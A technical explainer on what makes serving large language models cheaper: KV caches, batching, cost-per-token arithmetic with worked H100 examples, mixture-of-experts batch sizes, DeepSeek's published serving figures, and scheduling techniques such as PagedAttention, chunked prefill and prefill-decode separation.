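# Efficiency gains in serving large language models: what lowers the cost per token, how far it has fallen, and how much saving is left

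## How a language model is served and what its cost consists of

Serving a large language model, which engineers also call inference, means running the trained model to answer requests. A company trains a model more or less once, but every answer it serves afterward takes up time on expensive chips. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a short word or part of one. Suppliers bill by the million tokens, engineers measure a machine's speed in tokens per second, and the cost per token is what an operator spends to process one.

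The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. A chip runs the model by multiplying the numbers that represent a token by these weights, layer after layer, until the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The chips are processors built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Cost depends mostly on how many operations they can perform per second (compute) and how many bytes per second they can read from their own memory (memory bandwidth).

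### One request, from prompt to answer

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example in which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serves Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that anyone may download and serve. The model has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. Together, the chips can read 576 terabytes per second from memory. A user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets back an answer of 1,000, which makes the request a little longer than the average in production data.

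The first stage is prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. All 8,000 tokens go through each layer together, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed limits this stage, and the prompt takes about a millisecond of the rack's time at its rated speed. For each token, every layer also produces intermediate results, called keys and values, that later tokens will need. The chips store these in the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to process the entire prompt again for each token of the answer. For this request, the cache takes up roughly 280 megabytes.

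In the next phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token per pass, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes. It cannot generate the tokens in parallel because each one depends on those before it. Each pass runs the newest token through all the layers, reading the KV cache along the way, and adds one token to the answer and one entry to the cache.

Each of those passes has to fetch the weights from memory again, and this explains much of the cost of serving. A chip can only calculate with numbers held in the small memory beside its arithmetic units. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) reports that each layer of Llama 2 70B, an older model with 80 layers, takes up about 1.75 gigabytes, while the cache on a GPU holds 50 megabytes. Keeping the whole model in cache would take about 2,800 GPUs. On the number of chips normally used, later layers overwrite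 earlier ones during a pass, so the weights have to be fetched again from the first layer for the next token.

On Epoch AI's rack, reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, so the reading for 1,000 passes takes 0.87 seconds. The arithmetic for one user's whole answer takes about half a millisecond. If the rack served one user at a time, its arithmetic units would therefore be idle almost all the time.

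Serving many users at once spreads the work of fetching the weights across their requests. The weights are the same for everybody, so once the chip has fetched a block of them, it can apply that block to the newest token of hundreds of different answers before fetching the next. The requests processed together are called a batch. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX, Pope says that serving without batches can cost a thousand times more. He explains that a new pass through the weights starts about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, so batching need not cause a noticeable wait.

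Each user has their own KV cache, and the chip must read every one of them on every pass. With 8,000-token prompts, these reads take little time. An extra user on Epoch AI's rack adds half a millisecond of reading over the whole answer, compared with the 0.87 seconds that all users share, and throughput per rack keeps improving up to about 870 users. With very long prompts, cache reads dominate. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, calculate that for one user with a million tokens of context on the model Qwen-3.5-397B, the chip must read 15 gigabytes of cache per pass, about as much as the weights that the model uses for a single token.

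Most current large models complicate that last comparison because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the weights. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. With a single user, the chip could skip reading most of the weights. In a large batch, though, different tokens use different parts, and Erdil shows that together they need nearly all the weights. The design therefore reduces the arithmetic for every token, but it reduces the amount of reading only when the batch is small.

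### The cost of a token

The basic identity is a division:

**cost per token = hourly cost of a chip ÷ useful tokens the chip produces in that hour**

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) applies it to a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Purchase, power, cooling and maintenance come to $1.013 million over five years, which is about $23 an hour for the machine, or a little under $3 an hour per chip. If the machine produces 10,000 tokens per second, or 36 million an hour, a million tokens cost 64 cents. At 1,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $6.40, because the hourly cost is the same but the machine produces a tenth as many tokens.

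The hourly cost is mostly the price of equipment spread over its life. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data center drawing one gigawatt costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. The underlying model also includes the network, the building, land, substations, taxes, water, maintenance and on-site staff, and gives a total of about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of that, or 7%, at the prices and usage the model assumes. The assumed life of the chips matters far more. The annual cost is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven, so estimates of the hourly cost of the same chip can differ by almost a factor of two depending on when it is expected to become obsolete.

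An operator that rents chips pays for all this through a single hourly rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised offer was $3.53. Rent can be well above an owner's basic costs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) adds up depreciation, power and maintenance for Nvidia's A800 and gets about $0.79 an hour, while large cloud companies charged $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable chips. Both figures can be correct, because the lower one leaves out the building and staff, while the rent has to cover these and the cloud company's profit. Anyone estimating costs should state which figure they use.

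The hourly cost should include the pay of data center technicians but not the salaries of the researchers who design the next model, because those salaries stay the same however many tokens the company serves.

The number of useful tokens in the denominator depends on how fully the chip is used. The owner pays for a chip through the night whether or not requests arrive, and a half-empty batch costs nearly as much to run as a full one. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found that on identical H100 hardware, the cost per million tokens varied by a factor of up to 36.3 across the request rates tested. At one request per second, the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million tokens, more than the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model. Tokens that the system generates and then discards also do not count as useful.

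The cost per token also depends on which tokens are counted. Some figures cover only the tokens a model writes, while others include the ones it reads, which are usually far more numerous. Google has reported handling 1.2 billion tokens per second, which very likely includes both kinds. Using a ratio of eight tokens read for each one written, Epoch AI converts this to about 130 million written tokens per second. At that ratio, dividing the same bill by written tokens alone gives a cost per token nine times as high as dividing it by all tokens.

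### Four ways a task gets cheaper

Users want tasks done, and tokens are only the means. It helps to write the cost of a task as a product, where "work" stands for both arithmetic and memory reads:

**cost per task = tokens per task × work per token × (hourly cost of a chip ÷ useful work it does in that hour)**

The four quantities can improve separately, and the savings compound. If each improvement cut the cost by 20%, the task would cost 59% less.

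An operator can get more tokens from the same chip and model by keeping batches full, reusing work on prompts it has already processed, or running better code. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that rewritten kernels (the programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU) and related improvements cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

A provider can lower its hardware cost per unit of work by renting the same chip for less. More often, it does so by moving to a newer chip that costs more per hour but does enough extra work to more than offset the higher price.

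A provider can use a model that needs less work per token because it has fewer active weights, a smaller KV cache, or numbers stored with fewer bits (quantisation).

Finally, the task can take fewer tokens. OpenAI says it trained GPT‑5.6 to take a more direct path through a task. The company also reduced what the model reads, for instance by capping the output of any one software tool at 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit. The cost per token doesn't reflect such savings. It can also make a model look cheaper than it is, because a model with cheap tokens may reason at such length that its answers are expensive.

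The four terms are separate in the formula, but in practice lowering one can raise another. Ho and colleagues had models specify which parts of a long document they needed, so that the chip could skip the rest of the KV cache. The instructions for doing this made answers 17–38% longer. On Gemma-4-31B, the total amount of cached context read per answer still fell by 46%, with a loss of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. Measuring only the work per token would overstate the saving, because the answers were longer.

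### Serving cost, list price and why the difference matters

Serving cost is what the operator spends per token, and list price is what it charges the customer. The two can move separately, since a company may cut its price to win users while its costs stay the same, or halve its costs and keep the savings. Kimi K2.6 sells for $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin, while Kimi's maker sells close to cost. If that is right, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6, and the rest of the price difference is margin.

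Services also choose what to charge customers for, and many charge for reasoning tokens that the user never sees. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, Feng and Stiller (2026) let three models make more attempts at a programming task and compared the metered bills with the cost of running the chips. As the number of attempts grew, the bills rose faster than the costs in every configuration they measured.

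Forecasters care about serving cost because it determines how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. If each token takes half the chip time, the same chips can do twice the work. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips (Nvidia's GB200 and GB300) in existence at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on prompt length. It also estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025 on tasks current systems can handle. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power.

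The same cost determines whether selling tokens is profitable. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on computing power for serving. The remaining $1.8 billion covered only part of the $4.1 billion spent on computing for research and development and the $2.9 billion spent on staff.

Companies in that position may well follow a growth-first strategy, putting engineers, chips and money into new models, users and capacity before they cut the cost of serving. If they do, the claim goes, they could still cut that cost by a large amount with the models and chips they already have.

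## Working out the cost of a token

Whether operators could still save money depends on how low the cost per token can go with a given model and chip. The arithmetic for a rough lower bound is short and starts with the time one decode pass takes.

### The time of one pass

Each pass takes time for reading, which covers the weights and every user's KV cache, and for arithmetic:

**memory time = (bytes of weights + batch size × bytes of cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth**

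**compute time = 2 × active weights × batch size ÷ operations per second**

The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Active weights are the ones a token uses, which in a dense model means all of them. A chip can fetch the next weights while it is still calculating with the last ones, so the pass takes about as long as the slower of the two activities:

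**pass time = the larger of memory time and compute time**

A pass gives every request one new token. The cost follows directly:

**cost per token = number of chips × price of a chip per second × pass time ÷ batch size**

With a small batch, memory time is the longer of the two. Compute time grows in proportion to the batch and may eventually catch up. If the caches are small enough to ignore, a dense model reaches that point at

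**balanced batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)**

Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* puts the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which gives a balanced batch of 295 requests. With 8-bit weights, the chip has half as many bytes to read and calculates twice as fast, so the balanced batch is still 295. The size of the model doesn't affect this number. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope puts it at around 300 for most GPUs and says it has stayed fairly stable from the A100 to the B100 because compute and bandwidth have both grown.

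Erdil points out that once a batch exceeds the balanced size, adding requests slows all of them down without making tokens cheaper, so an operator with that much demand does better to start a second copy of the model.

### A worked example with 70 billion weights

This example uses a dense model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, which take up 70 gigabytes. It runs on H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and an assumed cost of $2 an hour. Every request has 2,000 tokens of context. If the model has the same shape as Llama 3 70B, each of its 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. At one byte per number, that is 164 kilobytes per token and 0.33 gigabytes per request.

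With a single request, one chip reads 70.3 gigabytes per pass, which takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. Twenty-one milliseconds on an H100 costs a little over a thousandth of a cent, so a million tokens cost about $11.70.

The weights leave 10 gigabytes of the chip's memory free, enough for the caches of about 30 requests. Eight chips sharing one copy of the model have 570 gigabytes free in total, enough for about 1,740 requests.

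| Chips | Requests | Pass time | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21.0 ms | 48 | 48 | $11.70 |
| 1 | 30 | 23.8 ms | 42 | 1,260 | $0.44 |
| 8 | 30 | 3.0 ms | 336 | 10,070 | $0.44 |
| 8 | 1,740 | 23.9 ms | 42 | 72,800 | $0.06 |

Processing 30 requests together on one chip, rather than a single request, cuts the cost per token by a factor of 26 and slows each user's answer by only 12%. Spreading those 30 requests over eight chips delivers each answer eight times as fast at the same cost per token, because the operator pays for eight times as many chips for an eighth of the time.

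The last drop, from 44 cents to 6, comes from memory capacity. Eight chips that each held their own copy of the model could serve about 240 requests between them. Sharing a single copy removes seven sets of weights, which frees 490 gigabytes for about 1,500 more caches.

At 1,740 requests, nearly six times the balanced batch size of 295, this deployment has still not reached its compute limit. Each additional request adds 98 microseconds of cache reading on one chip but only 71 microseconds of arithmetic, so arithmetic takes less time than memory reading at any batch size. Cost per million tokens levels off at about 5.4 cents. For this model and chip, an additional request adds as much arithmetic time as cache-reading time at around 1,450 tokens of context. Above that length, memory bandwidth sets the lower bound on cost.

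Long prompts make this bound much worse. Erdil calculates it for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, at 100,000 tokens of context. Its cache is about 360 kilobytes per token, so the chips read 36 gigabytes for each token they generate. At $2 an hour per chip, cache reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens, and a bigger batch doesn't reduce that.

### What the ideal leaves out

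In practice, serving a 70-billion-weight model on H100s costs more than 6 cents per million tokens. Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* compares the same kind of calculation with benchmark results for Llama 70B, in which real systems reached 20–50% of the theoretical throughput. At that throughput, the cost in the example would be 12 to 30 cents per million tokens.

Some of the gap arises because programs rarely reach the chip's rated speeds. Schreiber, in *Inference Performance from First Principles*, notes that one well-regarded routine for matrix multiplication achieves about 1,550 trillion operations per second out of a rated 1,980, and an attention routine reaches about 66% of its maximum. Memory reads and computation also overlap imperfectly. *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* adds the time for cache reads to the time for the rest of the pass. On that assumption, the pass with 1,740 requests would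 take about 37 milliseconds instead of 24, and the cost would rise from 6 cents to 9. The example also leaves no memory for the software and intermediate results, which need some in practice.

The estimate so far omits prefill. At the H100's rated speed, processing a prompt token takes 71 microseconds of one chip's time, which costs about 4 cents per million prompt tokens. If each request has 1,500 prompt tokens and 500 answer tokens, there are three prompt tokens for every token written. Prefill therefore adds 12 cents per million written tokens, twice the cost of decoding them. In a well-filled deployment, the prompt can easily cost more than the answer.

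The example leaves out idle time, because it assumes that 1,740 people are always waiting for an answer. If demand over the day averages half of what the chips could produce, each token costs twice as much.

The example also assumes that the eight chips running the model spend no time exchanging results. This is an optimistic simplification for the deployment with 1,740 requests, but it is plainly wrong for the one with 30 requests, where each pass takes only three milliseconds. Erdil's model quantifies the error in the second case.

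### Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

In a mixture of experts, compute time depends on the active weights only, but memory time in a large batch still depends on nearly all the weights. The balanced batch therefore grows by the ratio of total to active weights:

**balanced batch size for a mixture of experts ≈ 300 × total weights ÷ active weights**

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. The ratio of total weights to weights used is about 18, which puts the balanced batch at about 5,300 requests. Pope gets 2,000 to 3,000 in his lecture because he assumes the model activates 32 of the 256 experts in a layer, whereas DeepSeek gives the number as 8. Pope adds that operators usually use batches two or three times the calculated size, because real chips are less efficient than the formula assumes.

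Small batches are particularly unrewarding with these models. Erdil calculates the share of experts that a pass has to read as

**share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b**

where b is the batch size and s is the number of experts divided by the number active per token, assuming that tokens choose experts at random. For DeepSeek-V3, s is 32. A single request reads 3% of the experts. Thirty-two requests read 64% of them, or 2% per request, so a batch 32 times as large has cut the reading per request by only about a third. In a dense model it would have fallen by a factor of 32. At 100 requests the chips are reading 96% of the experts, and only from there on does the mixture of experts behave like a dense model.

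This explains Epoch AI's rule that a mixture-of-experts model costs less to serve than a dense model with the same total number of weights, but more than one with the same number of active weights.

A batch of thousands requires memory for thousands of caches, so the size of each cache limits how large a batch can be. DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for the dense Llama 405B (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025, *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*). *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that such compression allows batches large enough to bring the expert layers close to the balance point while users still get acceptable speed.

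The batch and the weights together don't fit on a single machine, so operators spread the experts over many chips. Each token then has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back in every layer. Mazurek and Schreiber estimate that this involves about nine times as much communication as splitting each matrix across the chips. Operators can hide much of the communication time by dividing the batch in two and processing one half while the other half's data is in transit, but only if the network is fast enough. Pope says that links between racks are typically about eight times slower than those within a rack, so he regards one rack as the practical limit for a layer of experts.

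### Erdil's model of cost against speed

Adding chips to speed up answers isn't free, although the eightfold speed-up for the 30 requests on eight chips seemed to be. If it were, operators would keep adding chips until answers appeared at once. Erdil's 2025 paper examines what stops them.

When several chips share a layer, each computes only part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next layer can begin. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer in the general case, though small groups of chips can use fewer. At four per layer, an 80-layer model needs 320 exchanges per token. On H100s, each exchange has a fixed delay of about 6.8 microseconds before any data moves, and launching the program for each step takes another 4 microseconds. These delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would limit the speed to just under 290 tokens per second even if reading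 the weights took no time.

Erdil adds this delay to the pass time:

**pass time = communication and launch time + the larger of memory time and compute time**

Communication time consists of a fixed delay, which is longer when more chips take part, and the time needed to move data. The time needed to move data grows with the batch because requests share the weights but each has its own intermediate results to send. Erdil also uses more cautious hardware figures than the worked example (70% of the rated arithmetic speed and 75% of the rated bandwidth) and rules out any arrangement that does not fit in memory.

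The model then calculates cost and speed for different numbers of chips, batch sizes and ways of dividing the work. For each cost per token, it keeps the arrangement that gives a single user the highest speed. This produces a curve of cost per token against speed per user for each language model.

For Llama 3 70B in 8 bits, the curve ends at 152 tokens per second, on 24 H100s. Beyond 24 chips, adding more makes answers slower, because the exchanges between chips take longer and there is little reading time left to save. Ordinary decoding therefore cannot reach the 336 tokens per second in the table above. A more typical arrangement uses seven chips and a batch of 109, and delivers 99 tokens per second at 37 cents per million tokens.

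In a simplified version with delays but unlimited network bandwidth, Erdil finds that the fastest possible arrangement costs only about three times the minimum set by arithmetic. The range of costs is far wider in practice, and he attributes this entirely to network bandwidth. To send less data per pass, an operator who wants more speed shrinks the batch below its balanced size, so each token carries more of the cost of reading the weights.

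Erdil also finds that at short contexts, doubling memory bandwidth reduces the time per token by 20% or less, because so much of that time goes to exchanges. He finds too that the speed at which operators can serve a dense model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, this rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion weights and 56 for one with 405 billion, which agrees with the speeds leading providers offered on Nvidia hardware in 2024.

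That agreement is decent evidence for the physical part of the model, but the evidence for its choice of a point on the curve is weaker. Erdil assumes that the value of a token to customers rises with some power of its speed, and picks the exponent that best fits the market data. He reports an exponent of about 3, while the arrangement with seven chips is based on 4. The shape of the curve is therefore more reliable than any claim about where a provider will choose to operate. The best commercial offer for Llama 3 70B was also faster at its price than Erdil's model allows. He infers that the provider used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass.

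How much more it costs to serve each user faster also depends on how well the chips are connected. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, raising the speed per user from 54 to 100 tokens per second nearly quadruples the measured cost on H100s, from $0.59 to $2.18 per million tokens. The same increase in speed adds only about a third to the cost on a GB200 rack, where fast links join 72 chips instead of eight.

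### DeepSeek's figures for one day

Operators almost never publish the numbers needed to check such calculations. DeepSeek published its own in early 2025, in an overview of its serving system on GitHub. The figures cover two models of the same design, V3 and the reasoning model R1, over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time.

On average, the service occupied 226.75 machines with eight Nvidia H800s each, or 1,814 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were already cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

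The cost of a token depends on how the bill is divided between prompt and output tokens. Charging all of it to the output tokens gives 52 cents per million. That is a fair estimate of the cost of producing a million output tokens for users like DeepSeek's, including the cost of processing their prompts. It is a poor measure of the cost of decoding alone, and would be misleading for a service with much longer or shorter prompts.

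The alternative is to charge each stage for the machines it used. DeepSeek reports that a machine handled about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, counting cached ones, or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At $16 an hour per machine, this gives:

| Way of sharing the bill | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything charged to output | – | $0.52 |
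| Each stage charged for its own machines | $0.06 | $0.30 |

The second method almost exactly reproduces the number of machines DeepSeek says it used. At those speeds, the day's input would have kept 95.5 machines busy around the clock and the output 131.4, for a total of 226.9. Cached tokens need hardly any work, so the whole cost of prefill could instead be assigned to the 266 billion tokens that the chips had to process. That gives about 14 cents per million.

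DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, which is slow by the standards of Erdil's curve and explains much of the low cost. Erdil's typical setup for DeepSeek-V3 delivers 116 tokens per second and costs $1.10 per million tokens.

The figures also give the batch size. DeepSeek decoded on groups of 18 machines. Each machine produced 14,800 tokens per second and each user received about 21, so a group was serving about 12,700 requests at a time. That is a little over twice the balanced batch of 5,300 and in line with Pope's rule of thumb.

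Even so, most of the arithmetic capacity went unused. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in its slower links to other chips. During decode, multiplying tokens by the active weights used only about 7% of the rated speed. By Erdil's formula, attention over caches averaging 4,989 tokens required about as many operations again. The rest of the time presumably went to reading caches, communicating and waiting for the busiest chip. Mazurek and Schreiber also point to the attention weights, about 10 gigabytes, which every chip in this design stores in full and has to read on each pass.

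Some of that slack was recoverable. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the open-source group LMSYS, describes running the same model on 96 H100s with 2,000-token prompts. The system produced 22,300 output tokens per second per machine, which works out to 20 cents per million. The comparison is somewhat favorable to LMSYS because its test had shorter contexts and a steady load, while DeepSeek was serving the public.

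DeepSeek calculated its widely reported profit margin of 545% by pricing every token of the day at R1's rates: $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. At those rates, revenue would be $562,027. Subtracting the $87,072 cost leaves a profit of 5.45 times the cost, or about 85% of revenue, which is how companies usually report gross margin.

DeepSeek's actual revenue was lower than that because V3 sold for much less than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid a reduced rate at night. The cost figure is also partly hypothetical, since it uses an assumed rent and leaves out the hours when DeepSeek lent idle machines to its researchers.

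## Batching requests and keeping the batch full

The 6-cent figure in the worked example depends on keeping 1,740 requests in the batch at all times. In practice, users send requests at random times, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) tested a scheduler on conversations shared by ChatGPT users, in which the median answer was about 415 tokens and a tenth of answers were longer than 834. An operator who wants full batches has to keep replacing requests as they finish.

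### Continuous batching

Early serving software such as Nvidia's FasterTransformer read all the prompts in a batch, decoded until the longest answer was complete, and only then started the next batch. *SUN* (2026) notes that chips often sat idle once the shorter requests had finished.

Orca, a research system from 2022, replaces any finished requests with waiting ones after every pass. Engineers call this continuous batching.

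Suppose a chip has room for two requests and four are waiting. A needs six tokens, B two, C three and D two. Leaving prefill aside, the passes look like this:

| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batches, slot 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | C | C | C |
| Fixed batches, slot 2 | B | B | – | – | – | – | D | D | – |
| Continuous, slot 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | – | | |
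| Continuous, slot 2 | B | B | C | C | C | D | D | | |

Fixed batches take nine passes to generate the 13 tokens and leave five slots empty. Continuous batching takes seven passes and leaves one slot empty, which a fifth request could use. Request C finishes after five passes instead of nine. The difference grows with the size of the batch, because a fixed batch runs until its longest answer is finished.

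Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that their system, vLLM, handled up to 22 times as many requests per second as FasterTransformer, and up to 8 times as many as a version of Orca that used memory as wastefully as FasterTransformer. If both maxima came from the same test, continuous batching alone let Orca handle a little under three times as many requests per second as FasterTransformer. Kwon, Li and colleagues reconstructed Orca themselves because the original was not publicly available.

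### Paging the KV cache

Memory limits how many requests continuous batching can run at once. Before vLLM, serving software stored each request's KV cache in one unbroken block of memory. Because the answer's length was not known in advance, the software reserved enough space for the longest possible answer.

Kwon and colleagues served a model with 13 billion weights on a chip that had 12 gigabytes left for caches, enough for about 15,700 tokens. Reserving space for 2,048 tokens per request leaves room for seven requests. If each request used only 500 tokens, the same memory could hold 31. In the systems they profiled, only 20–38% of the cache memory held data in use.

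PagedAttention reduces wasted cache memory by borrowing from the way operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks, which hold 16 tokens each by default and can sit anywhere in memory. A table records which blocks belong to which request. A request receives a new block only when its last one is full, so it never wastes more than part of a block. Looking up the blocks makes the attention step 20–26% slower. Even so, vLLM, which uses PagedAttention, sustained 1.7 to 2.7 times the request rate of an Orca variant that knew the length of every answer in advance, and 2.7 to 8 times that of a variant that always reserved space for the maximum length.

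Paging saves more when memory is scarce. In the worked example, a single H100 had room for 30 requests and produced a million tokens for 44 cents. If only 20–38% of its cache memory were useful, it would hold 6 to 11 requests, and a million tokens would cost between $1.11 and $1.99. On eight chips, the same waste would raise the cost only from 6 cents to between 7 and 9 cents, because even the reduced batch is large enough to share each read of the weights among many requests. Kwon and colleagues also found that paging helped less when a machine with plenty of memory served short conversations.

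According to *GenAI for Systems* (2026), continuous batching and memory-efficient attention are now standard in the main serving engines. An operator that runs current open-source software already has these savings.

### Splitting long prompts into chunks

Before a new request can join the batch, the chip has to process its prompt. In the timeline above, C's prompt would delay A's answer between the second and third passes. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 4,000-token prompt occupied Falcon-180B for about 1,150 milliseconds, while a decode pass for 32 requests took about 200. At the time, vLLM processed waiting prompts before continuing answers in progress, and under load some answers stalled for several seconds.

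The Sarathi-Serve scheduler splits each prompt into chunks and processes one chunk alongside each decode pass. It gives every pass a budget of, say, 512 tokens. It first allots one token to each answer in progress, then serves partly processed prompts, and gives new requests whatever remains. With 100 answers in progress, 412 tokens are left for prompts, so a 4,000-token prompt takes ten passes and doesn't interrupt any answer.

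The extra work adds little time because decode leaves most of the arithmetic capacity idle. In theory, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 200 tokens per pass on an A100, but Agrawal and colleagues found that this happened at 500 to 600 tokens when the model was spread over several chips. Orca put the whole prompt into one pass, which could make that pass take 28 times as long as a decode-only pass.

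Chunks that are too small waste time because the chip has to reread the cache of all earlier chunks for each new one. Chunk size also matters because the chip multiplies matrices in tiles of fixed size. In some cases, a chunk of 257 tokens took 32% longer than one of 256 because the extra token needed another tile.

Sarathi-Serve handled up to 2.6 times as many requests per second as vLLM on Mistral-7B, 3.7 times as many on Yi-34B and 5.6 times as many on Falcon-180B. These figures compare the highest loads at which 99% of the gaps between tokens stay within a set limit. An operator that doesn't guarantee a steady output speed would gain less, because vLLM's scheduler already kept decode batches large.

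### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Even a chunk of a prompt delays the answers processed in the same pass. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by splitting the chips into two groups. One group processes prompts and sends the resulting KV caches to the other, which generates the answers.

In one example, a 13-billion-weight model received prompts of 512 tokens and gave answers of 64. One A100 handling both prefill (reading the prompt) and decoding (generating the answer) could serve 1.6 requests per second within the promised response times. A chip doing only prefill could handle 5.6 requests per second, and one doing only decoding could handle 10. Two prefill chips and one decoding chip can therefore serve 10 requests per second together, or 3.3 per chip, about twice the rate of a chip doing both jobs.

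In tests on chat traffic, DistServe sustained 2.0 to 4.6 times vLLM's request rate and 1.6 to 7.4 times the rate of software that split prompts into chunks. Moving the caches took less than 0.1% of total time for a model with 175 billion weights, but this relied on fast links within each machine.

Separation also lets an operator buy different hardware for each stage. Microsoft's *Splitwise improves GPU usage by splitting LLM inference phases*, from January 2024, describes such clusters, with a third pool of machines that can handle either stage as demand shifts. Microsoft reports 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power, which would cut the cost per token by 57%.

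Traffic from a commercial service produced a smaller gain. In *Mooncake*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the system behind Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They replayed 23,000 real requests, averaging about 8,000 prompt tokens and 194 answer tokens, on 20 machines with a stand-in model. With ten machines for each stage, Mooncake delivered tokens within the promised tenth of a second for nearly all requests, compared with 57% for vLLM on 20 machines. Overall, Mooncake could handle about 75% more requests within the limits. The paper's headline gain of 525% comes from simulated long prompts, for which vLLM had to process requests one at a time.

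The machines also have to be split between prefill and decode in the right ratio. In a smaller test by Qin and colleagues, three prefill machines and one decode machine worked well, but with two of each, users waited longer for the first token than with vLLM.

The gains in these papers can't simply be multiplied together. The largest ones for paging, chunking and separation (8, 5.6 and 7.4) have a product of more than 300, but each comes from a different model, baseline and promised speed. Chunking and separation are also largely alternative solutions to the same problem.

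Serving software widely supports separation, but it is less clear how many operators use it. Hao AI Lab (2025) reports that few people used it in 2024 because it required rebuilding existing systems, and that nearly every major serving framework now supports it. The lab is the group behind DistServe, so it is judging its own idea. *Beyond the Buzz*, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of configurations, finds that large-scale deployment remains limited and that separation helps most with larger models and when prompts make up most of the traffic. In slides on the same work, Mitra, Borkar and colleagues show that on DeepSeek-R1, shared chips with chunked prompts are competitive with separation when answers make up most of the work.

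Small operators have further reasons to run both stages on the same chips. *AIConfigurator* (2026) notes that shared chips often perform better in smaller deployments, and that moving caches can cancel the gain from separating the stages when prompts are short. *FairBatching* (2025) notes that shared chips need no rebalancing when the mix of prompts and answers changes. For a chat service on a few machines, chunking is probably enough.

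Separating prefill from decode makes more sense when prompts are very long. Zhong and colleagues point out that the cache grows in proportion to prompt length while attention computation grows with its square, so transferring the cache takes a smaller share of the time. Mooncake also spreads the prefill of one long prompt over several machines, where each runs some of the layers and passes chunks on to the next. Decode would gain nothing from this arrangement, so it helps to configure the prefill and decode machines separately.

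### Choosing a batch size for a promised speed

An operator that promises a certain speed can work out the largest batch that will deliver it. At 50 tokens per second, a pass may take at most 20 milliseconds, which have to cover the exchanges between chips and the reading of weights and caches. Rearranging the formula for pass time gives

**largest batch = ((1 ÷ promised speed − fixed delay) × memory bandwidth − bytes of weights) ÷ bytes of cache per request**

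provided that the caches fit in memory and the arithmetic takes less time than the reading. The table applies this to the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on eight H100s, using Erdil's delay of 3.5 milliseconds per pass and 75% of the rated bandwidth. It covers decode only.

| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Largest batch | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1,740 (memory is full) | $0.09 |
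| 50 | 800 | $0.11 |
| 70 | 450 | $0.14 |
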